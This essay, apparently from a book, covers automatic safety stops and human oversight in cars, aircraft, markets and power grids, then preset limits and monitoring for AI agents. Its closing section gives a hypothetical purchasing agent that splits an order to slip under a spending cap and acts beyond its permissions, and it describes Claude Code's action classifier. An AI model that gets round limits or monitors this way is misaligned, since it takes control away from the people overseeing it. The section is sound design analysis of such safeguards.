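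Recordings from ordinary roads show that danger can grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 automation. They selected 2,031 in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

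A car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second is 3 seconds from a collision. If the driver takes over but does not brake for another second, 2 seconds remain. That delay is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active during and after a handover. It does not show that taking over made things worse, since many drivers took over because the gap was closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done next.

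These drivers also relied little on requests to take over. In takeovers with braking or steering, 65.6 per cent began to intervene before the automation switched off. They had noticed the need to act without being told, which a driver who is reading cannot do.

### Why better automation makes people slower

Improving an automated system makes failures rarer, but it also makes the person less prepared for those that remain. Experimenters have studied four causes of this.

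In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double-length step, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three. There is more to look at on a road than on Mackworth's dial, but the driver of a reliable automated car has far fewer than 24 events an hour to respond to.

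Carmakers try to counter this by checking whether the driver is still involved. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, used owners' videos to time the alerts that a Tesla from about 2017 gave when its driver was not holding the wheel. The display began to pulse 2 seconds after the first message. The car beeped after 15 seconds, began to slow down after about 30 and switched on its hazard lights after 37. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than a kilometre in 37 seconds. Such alerts can regain a driver's attention, but they work too slowly to help with an obstacle already in view.

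**Misplaced trust.** Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, put 32 BMW employees in a simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 kilometres an hour. At times the car prompted them to watch the road because it could not reliably assess something ahead, such as a person beside a broken-down vehicle. Usually nothing happened, but in two cases a person or a piece of equipment moved into the lane two seconds after the prompt, four seconds before the car would get there, and the car did not respond.

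Gold and colleagues left out drivers who had spotted the situation before the request. Of the rest, those who were only watching the road failed to intervene in 10 of 33 cases. Those who also had their hands on the wheel failed in 2 of 20, although this difference could be due to chance. Every driver in a comparison group without automation changed lanes. The drivers who did intervene took 2.11 seconds to do so after the danger appeared, compared with 1.70 for the manual drivers. Some of those who did nothing had expected the car to deal with the problem, and two seconds of looking at the road did not change their minds.

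People who have stopped following the traffic lose situation awareness and need time to find out where the other cars are. In a study reported in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020), 34 people watched video clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road. Their count of the cars improved with longer clips and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

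In a second experiment, 32 people watched clips and had to choose between doing nothing, braking, and swerving left or right. Some clips showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill. After watching for 9 seconds, people chose correctly in only 75 per cent of the dangerous scenes. With 1 second, the danger in front kept them from checking the mirror. They were sitting at a screen with nothing else to do, so a driver looking up from a game would probably do worse.

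People need extra time when an event contradicts what they expected. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested this with 113 drivers who read a text for six minutes while their simulated car followed another at 110 kilometres an hour. The car in front then pulled out and revealed a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached from behind in the next lane. The scene came from an earlier study, in which 59 per cent of drivers collided with another vehicle.

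Schnebelen and colleagues also gave the drivers a series of mental tests and used the results to predict who would avoid a collision, with about 71 per cent accuracy. A good spatial memory helped most. Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions were more likely to crash, perhaps because they had concentrated harder on the text.

This scene combines surprise with heavy traffic and a reading task. Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating surprise by comparing first and second takeovers in the same experiments. The second was 1.00 second faster on average, though practice explains some of the gain. In a few studies drivers could predict the request, and they took over about half a second sooner. Most participants know that an experiment will eventually require them to act, so a first takeover on a real road, after months without one, may well be slower than any of these figures.

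### The crash in Tempe

All these weaknesses mattered on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if the system made a mistake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report.

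| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser scanner, detects her; the system classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | The system classifies her as a stationary vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
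| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and can no longer steer round her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour |

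The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. It was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour, or 20 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, it needed about 29 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at its travelling speed. That left about four seconds to decide. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

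Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary interventions, because the system often detected dangers that did not exist. During that second, the system could check whether the danger was real or the operator could take over, but the system gave the operator no warning until the second had passed. The car would then brake hard if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would only sound the alert and slow down gradually. By a rough calculation, full braking as soon as the delay began would have reduced the impact speed to less than 30 kilometres an hour.

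Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the approach with its braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

This left the operator as the only protection. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and got her hands on the wheel just before the car hit. That was fast compared with responses in the takeover experiments, but she needed to start several seconds earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failure to guard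 against complacency as a contributing cause.

In 2017 Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed the operator's phone. After the crash, Uber went back to two people, removed the delay in braking, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

Airline pilots seem much better placed than drivers because they train for resolution advisories and don't have to work out for themselves which way to go.

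James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings of TCAS advisories around Boston to check how pilots respond. They reported in 2007 that only 13 per cent of pilots responded as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen.

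Some of the pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. The recordings are also two decades old and cover one region, so they are a poor guide to how today's crews behave. But they do show that a clear instruction, thorough training and a strict rule together did not produce the response the designers had assumed in their calculations.

Airbus has since connected TCAS to the autopilot, an option that European regulators first certified on the A380 in 2009. When TCAS issues an advisory, the autopilot, if on, flies the climb or descent while the crew monitors it. If the autopilot is off, the pilot's display shows how far to raise or lower the nose. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly by hand.

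Besides improving compliance, the connection lets the aircraft climb or descend further before the closest approach. With a 15-second threshold, an autopilot that begins the manoeuvre after one second moves the aircraft about 310 feet by that point, compared with 210 feet for a pilot who takes five seconds. The autopilot also avoids the excessive manoeuvres of a startled pilot, which can injure passengers or bring the aircraft close to a third one. However, the pilots now watch the manoeuvre instead of carrying it out, and they have only a few seconds to notice a mistake.

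### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, does not rely on drivers to react quickly. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first at up to 60 kilometres an hour and, since a 2022 amendment, at up to 130. The driver may stop watching the road but must remain able to take over.

The system must continually check whether the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of attention or presence in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If the driver does not respond to a warning within 15 seconds, the system must ask the driver to take over.

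The car's request that the driver take over, which the regulation calls a *transition demand*, must escalate within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

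At 130 kilometres an hour, a car that waits ten seconds and then stops at this rate covers about 520 metres. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop before getting there. It often cannot detect an unexpected obstacle from that far away, so if a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

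The regulation bases its standard for this emergency response partly on a model of an attentive driver, who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It allows at least ten seconds for a driver who has been doing something else, compared with just over one second for an attentive driver.

Almost all the drivers in the table above could make a first input within ten seconds, but Lu's experiments suggest that some would still not be fully aware of the traffic around them. A driver who has been asleep needs even longer. In a simulator study of such drivers, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the car raised the seat, repeated its alarm and came to a stop after 30 seconds.

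*Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment on what the fallback adds. Its 24 drivers were playing Tetris when a simulated car signalled them to take over. Each driver got this signal twice, once at a junction where another car took their right of way and once on a motorway with a broken-down vehicle ahead. One version of the car gave up control after the signal. Another stopped by itself if the driver did not respond. A third did the same, and also repeated the warning to drivers who had not reacted and marked the safe and unsafe directions on the windscreen.

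| Version | Drivers who acted | Drivers who did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes to the driver at once | 9 of 10 avoided a crash | 0 of 8 |
| Car stops if there is no response | 4 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Car also repeats the warning and marks the way | 10 of 15 | 1 of 1 |

The fallback saved four of the five drivers who did nothing. It could not protect those who took over and then made the wrong decision. The groups are too small to show whether having a fallback made drivers more careless. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, which is why the regulation treats a stop as the way to minimise risk rather than remove it.

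### Vetoes under time pressure

Designers sometimes offer a timed veto, level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, as a compromise between speed and human control. Pressing a button takes less skill than taking over a moving car. But to use a veto well, the person still has to notice the machine's announcement, understand the plan, compare it with the situation and find any mistake.

Takeover studies suggest how long that takes, although they did not test vetoes directly. With a three-second window, more than half of the readers in the earlier example would not have touched the controls in time. Within five seconds most would have, but Lu's viewers needed at least seven seconds to build their picture of the traffic. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier review in which the figure is much longer, with people often needing about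 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over.

People also tend to give up accuracy when they feel rushed. In the experiment by Usai and colleagues, the third version of the car drew a red wall along the occupied left lane and a green arrow towards the free lane on the right. Three of its eight drivers still steered left into the traffic, two of them almost immediately. In a separate test, eight people collected objects in a virtual warehouse against the clock while lights and sounds warned them whenever they left the marked path. The warnings did not significantly change the time they spent off the path. One person understood what the sound meant and ignored it to save time.

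Clearer advice from the machine can improve such decisions, as the arrow did in Eriksson and colleagues' study. But a person with a veto is supposed to catch the machine's errors, and someone who has time only to follow the arrow will also follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, and it affects experienced operators as well as beginners.

Even a person who judges independently may do little good if the machine is usually right. Suppose a machine announces 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and the person judges 75 per cent of them correctly, the share that Lu's viewers got right in dangerous scenes after nine seconds. The person would stop 7 or 8 of the wrong actions and about 250 of the right ones. Giving the person a veto would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did more than 30 times as much harm as a needless veto. People who have seen the machine succeed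 hundreds of times would probably veto much less often and let more of its mistakes through.

A person who does not veto an announced action may agree with it, may still be thinking, or may not have noticed the announcement. The record looks the same in each case, so an organisation cannot use the absence of vetoes as evidence that somebody approved the machine's actions.

The automatic emergency descent on the Airbus A350 avoids this problem because it treats a lack of response as a sign that the crew cannot act, rather than as approval. A needless descent also does far less harm than leaving unconscious pilots at cruising altitude, and the only question for the crew is whether they are already dealing with the loss of pressure.

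People can make better use of a few seconds if they are prepared. Lu tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator whose car approached a zebra crossing. In one condition, the car asked the driver to watch the road 12 seconds before the crossing, then issued a takeover request only if pedestrians stepped out, 5 seconds before it would hit them. In the other, drivers got only the takeover request. Drivers who got the earlier prompt looked at the road sooner, took over better and reported a lower workload. They still had five seconds to respond to the request, but they had already had seven seconds to see what was ahead. The car could give this prompt because a map showed where the crossing was, so the method works for foreseeable dangers but not for a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly.

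## When several automatic stops act at once

Designers usually test an automatic stop on one car, one generator or one trading firm. But cars share roads, generators share power grids and trading firms share markets, so when one stops, conditions change for the others. A stop that is safe for one can therefore be unsafe for the group.

A *stop-loss order*, for example, is an instruction to sell a share as soon as its price falls to a level the investor chose in advance. The order limits that investor's loss, but the sale pushes the price down a little further, which may set off the next investor's order.

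### How one stop sets off another

Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by *s* cents. For each cent the price falls, *n* stop-loss orders take effect, and each sale lowers the price by another *k* cents. Every cent of decline then causes a further *g* = *nk* cents. As long as *g* is below 1, the total decline is

*s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *g*)

If the news takes 10 cents off the price and *g* is 0.5, the price falls 20 cents in all. If *g* is 0.9, it falls 100 cents. If *g* is 1 or more, it keeps falling until no orders remain in its path.

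*g* depends on how close together the thresholds are. Suppose 90 investors have stop-loss orders, and each sale lowers the price by 1 cent. If their thresholds are spread evenly over a range of 100 cents, *g* is 0.9, and if the range is 180 cents, *g* is 0.5. If all 90 thresholds are at the same price, a fall to that price triggers every order and lowers the price by another 90 cents.

The calculation applies to any group of machines that worsen a shared signal by reacting to it. Besides spreading the thresholds, designers can add a delay. Machines that wait a second before acting will not react to a disturbance that lasts half a second, but they have no protection while they wait.

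### Market-wide halts and price bands

Exchanges try to break such chains by pausing trading. The United States introduced *market-wide halts* after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day. Under the current rules, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, trading ends for the day. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *WHO CAN SAY NO?* that exchanges set these levels while everyone is calm, so that nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading.

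American exchanges set a *price band* for each share, refusing trades too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5 per cent for most large companies during most of the day. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The price bands date from 2013. American shares did not have them on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. The fall did not trigger the market-wide halt, whose first threshold was then 10 per cent.

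One large seller that afternoon was a fund that was using a program to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second. The last 6 points of the drop took five thousandths of a second, as about 400 contracts traded through stop orders.

The exchange company CME had a safeguard against this kind of chain. As IFM (2011) explains, its computers pause trading if stop-loss orders would otherwise trade outside a set price range. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The pause in this case lasted five seconds. Afterwards the selling eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the end of its selling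 did not start the recovery.

CME Group argued in testimony that the pause had helped the market recover. It was defending its own product, but regulators' slides (SEC and CFTC, 2010) also show the rebound starting with the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event cannot show what would have happened without it. Prices may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers.

The share exchanges had no equivalent pause, and share prices kept falling after futures trading had paused. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed automatic trading in an individual share, but other exchanges could keep trading it. Slowing trading on one exchange can send orders to places with fewer buyers, although it is unclear how much this added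 to the fall. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and brief pauses across the linked markets.

### A thousand halts in one morning

The new price bands caused a different problem on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares had fallen by more than 8 per cent overnight. The bands halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note the SEC published that December. That is an average of nearly three halts each, so many must have resumed trading and then stopped again.

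The halts caused the most trouble for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade at their own price. Professional traders normally keep the two prices close. When a fund is cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. That morning they often could not tell what the shares were worth, because many had halted or not yet opened, and they could not sell a halted share to offset the risk of buying the fund. Many traders withdrew, so the funds' prices fell further and set off more halts. At their lowest points, two large funds that tracked the S&P 500 were down 26 per cent and about 8 per cent.

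Each halt followed its rule, and a pause in one share probably gave buyers time to appear. But hundreds of separate pauses removed the prices that traders needed to value everything else. A market-wide halt avoids this by stopping all shares together, but the S&P 500 had not fallen the 7 per cent needed to trigger one.

### Selling before the halt

A trading halt can also make a crash worse before the halt begins. Suppose a trader must raise cash today and the market is close to a threshold that would end trading. The trader might not be able to sell later, so they sell now, which moves the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It differs from a chain of stop-loss orders because people respond to the halt before it happens.

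China's market-wide trading halts appeared to produce a clear magnet effect in January 2016. Under a rule its exchanges introduced at the start of the year, a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 per cent limit in the early afternoon. When trading resumed, it fell to the 7 per cent limit within minutes. On 7 January the index hit both limits so soon after the opening that investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening and said that it had produced a magnet effect.

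The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But investors also had other reasons to sell, because the Chinese currency was weakening and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. On 11 January, when the halts were no longer in force, the index again fell about 5 per cent.

Theory generally supports the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may bring their trades forward as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Hui Chen and three colleagues similarly concluded in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the threshold.

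Studies of the magnet effect have reached different results. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits by David Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. A 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggers a short auction. In a 2001 laboratory study by Lucy Ackert and colleagues, traders brought trades forward when a halt would close the market for good, but the halt rule did not push prices further from the asset's true value. The rush may therefore depend on how much a stop would restrict sellers. A five-minute auction delays them only briefly, whereas a closure for the rest of the day may leave them unable to sell.

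The American market-wide halts were triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, each time at the 7 per cent threshold. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index never fell as far as the second threshold of 13 per cent, although it closed about 12 per cent down on 16 March. In 2021 a working group of the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended and recommended keeping the thresholds. The group was assessing its own members' rules, however, and on three of the four days the halt came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to build up. Still, the two thresholds were six points apart, compared with two in China, and the rapid second fall seen there did not follow.

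### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, automatic stops helped to black out mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Bialek (2026), 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first blackout on the continental European grid that rising voltage and a chain of generator disconnections helped cause.

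The voltage on a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power that day, which held the voltage down. They also had overvoltage protection, which disconnects a generator before high voltage can damage it. Each disconnection protected one plant but also stopped it from absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for the others.

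The voltage rise began shortly after 12:32 p.m., when large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Most such plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 while producing 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) give the following sequence.

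| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Solar and wind plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
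| 12:33:24 | The last line to France disconnects | |

The first trip also removed 165 megavars of reactive power, according to a chart in *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. The second group of plants disconnected 19 seconds later, and the third only about one second after that.

Spanish voltages stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had none before the collapse.

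### Whether the protection settings were correct

The panel found that some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Some also disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, and that some plants reacted to voltage measured away from their grid connection.

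Even correct settings left little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit is 420. Depending on their age, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at, or just above, the grid's highest permitted operating voltage.

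It is unclear how much of the chain better settings would have prevented. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel does not know why most of the plants in the third group disconnected, and that the loss may have exceeded 1,100 MW. pv magazine reports that the panel could not find the cause of some disconnections because data were missing. The panel's simulations show, however, that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

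Spain has coils called shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and which operators had to switch on by hand. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had switched some off a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and did not have time to reconnect them.

The companies involved emphasise different parts of this evidence. Red Eléctrica (2026) points to incorrect disconnections and to generators that did too little to control the voltage, and says the report found no breach by Red Eléctrica that could have caused the blackout. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, gives more weight to the grid's lack of automatic voltage control and counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The panel assigned no liability, and its recommendations address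 both the generators' settings and the manual switching.

A second layer of automatic protection, *load shedding*, disconnects some customers when a grid loses generation and its frequency falls, to restore the balance between supply and demand. It worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the voltage from rising. EPRI notes that load shedding can make overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded. It can also cut off rooftop solar panels on the same local lines, which removes generation that the grid needs.

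More inertia, the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the grids of Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of sync with the rest of Europe.

Part of this danger was already known from July 2021, when Spain and Portugal briefly separated from the European grid after faults during a wildfire in France. New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July* reports that about 3,800 MW of small and medium-sized generation disconnected itself. *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), a notice from ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, called it essential to avoid such disconnections.

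### How two aircraft avoid choosing the same direction

TCAS handles a similar problem by exchanging messages between aircraft. Two aircraft on converging paths detect the same danger at about the same time. If each chose its escape independently, both might climb and still collide.

When one aircraft's TCAS selects a climb, it radios the other aircraft's TCAS to restrict it to a descent. If the second system has not yet chosen a direction, it selects a descent, even if its own calculation would have favoured a climb. The systems repeat these messages about once a second while the advisory lasts.

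Sometimes both aircraft select the same direction before either receives the other's message. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique numerical address, and the aircraft with the higher number then reverses its choice. This rule lets both computers determine which aircraft should reverse without exchanging more messages, but it doesn't take into account which aircraft could climb better.

This exchange worked even over Überlingen, where only one crew followed its instruction. However, TCAS is easier to coordinate than a power grid. It usually handles two aircraft built to one international standard, whereas Spain had thousands of plants, many too small for the grid operator to monitor. TCAS can coordinate the two aircraft only if both have it.

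### Design rules for stops that share a system

Designers can reduce the chance of a cascade by spreading thresholds so that one disturbance does not trigger every stop at once. Germany did this with solar panels. An old rule made them disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. By 2011, well over 10,000 MW of panels had that setting, while the European grid kept a reserve of 3,000 MW for sudden losses. From 2012 the German government required owners to refit roughly 300,000 installations so that they would disconnect at different frequencies or reduce their output gradually. The gap between those two figures is a strong argument for the refit, but the mass disconnection it was meant to prevent never happened, so there is no accident to compare it with.

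Staggering thresholds is less reliable where people can anticipate them, as they can in markets. China's limits were staggered, but the gap between them was too small to stop a second rush of selling. A wider gap seems better, though the evidence for this comes from four days in one country in March 2020.

In the blackout, some plants had no delay before disconnecting, which is evidence for adding one. Britain has run a long programme to persuade owners to change their settings so that generators stay connected through short disturbances. The delay must still be shorter than the time high voltage takes to damage the equipment, so it cannot replace voltage control on the grid.

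The evidence for coordinating automatic stops is strongest in aviation, where engineers can test whether two computers choose opposite directions. In markets, the evidence comes from failures. Futures stopped while shares kept falling in 2010, and shares stopped while the funds that held them kept trading in 2015. A mismatch remained in March 2020, when futures reached their overnight limit of 5 per cent and traders could not use them to judge how much further shares would fall at the opening. CME widened the limit to 7 per cent that October to match the first market-wide threshold.

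Tests of the whole system have to include several stops acting together. Calculations on the morning of the blackout showed that the Spanish grid could survive the loss of any single component, but they did not test for a chain in which one loss causes the next. The panel recommends joint drills for grid operators and power producers, and a check after every unexpected disconnection, even a harmless one. Such a check could have revealed a wrong setting before it mattered. The panel's simulations support the diagnosis, but nobody has measured how many cascades the drills would prevent.

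A stop also needs a planned restart. After the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges agreed on common reopening rules, which took effect in 2017. If the main exchange cannot match buyers and sellers within the permitted price range, it extends the pause and widens the range while the other exchanges wait. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Reconnecting solar panels too early can collapse a small restarted grid. The panel therefore recommends realistic restart tests every three years.

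Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate an interruption or when the system may start again.

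## Preset limits for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that can also act through tools, for example to search the web, run commands on a computer, send emails or place orders. Given a goal, the agent chooses an action, reads the result and repeats the process, sometimes for hours. Checking every action would take up much of the time the agent is supposed to save, so people set operating limits in advance, as they do for fast vehicles.

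The model only writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries the request out. Designers can build limits into this software, which then applies them whatever the model writes, like the monitor in a run-time assurance system. They can also tell the model what not to do, but a model may misread an instruction or give it too little weight. Perez reports that agents under test in 2026 acted outside their intended bounds.

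### A purchasing agent's day

Suppose a company with five cafés has an agent buy its supplies. The manager sets these limits:

- A *permission list* names what the agent may do, which is to read the stock records, search catalogues and order from 20 approved suppliers.
- *Spending caps* allow £500 for each order and £2,000 a day.
- A *rate cap* allows five orders an hour.
- An *isolated workspace*, or sandbox, contains a copy of the stock records. The agent edits the copy, and the manager checks the changes in the evening before transferring them to the real records.
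- A *time limit* ends any task after 30 minutes.
- *Required approval* makes the agent wait for the manager's consent before it agrees to repeat payments.
- An *automatic pause* stops the agent after three refusals in a row, until the manager restarts it.

The agent then has a bad day.

| Time | What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Orders milk for £180 | The order goes through, correctly |
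| 08:15 | Orders decaffeinated coffee instead of ordinary coffee, for £160 | No limit applies, and the order goes through |
| 09:30 | Confuses cases of cups with single packs and orders 40 cases for £2,400 | The £500 cap blocks the order |
| 09:35 | Splits the same purchase into five orders of £480 | Three go through before the daily cap blocks the fourth |
| 11:00 | Tries three cheaper sellers that the manager has not approved | The permission list blocks each attempt, and the third refusal pauses the agent |
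| 12:00 | Keeps reloading a supplier's broken web page | The time limit ends the task |
| 14:00 | Deletes one café's stock records while tidying them | The manager notices in the evening and discards the copy |
| 15:00 | Tries to accept a year's coffee subscription at £150 a month | The agent has to ask, and the manager declines |
| 15:30 | Repeats a £20 sugar order because no confirmation appears | Five go through before the rate cap blocks the sixth |
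| 16:00 | Orders the next day's milk for £180 | The daily cap blocks an order the cafés need |

The daily cap did not prevent the mistake with the cups, but it kept the cost to £1,440. The order cap had failed because the agent, after being refused, found a route that the cap did not cover. Unlike designers of AEB, designers of agents have to allow for the system trying to get round its own limits. In this case, the software could have added up orders for the same goods before comparing the total with the cap.

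The subscription would have cost £1,800 over the year, but its first payment was only £150, which would have brought the day's spending to £1,930. Caps that count only payments already due would have let it through, just as Knight Capital's position limits did not count outstanding orders. The refusal of the milk was a nuisance intervention, caused by earlier mistakes that had used up the day's allowance. None of the limits could catch the wrong coffee, because they check sellers, prices and numbers of orders, not whether the goods are correct.

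Real agents have made similar mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small vending machine in its office in 2025. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. A later version did better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A permission list could have blocked the fish order. Preventing the below-cost cube sales would have required a minimum selling price, since a spending cap does not restrict selling prices.

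### The limits on a coding agent

Programmers use agents to write and test software, and a mistaken command can delete data or publish a password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts the agent's actions:

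1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review them with software that records each version.
3. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a *classifier*, a second language model that decides whether to block them.

The classifier applies more than twenty rules, including rules against mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and changing the agent's own permissions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

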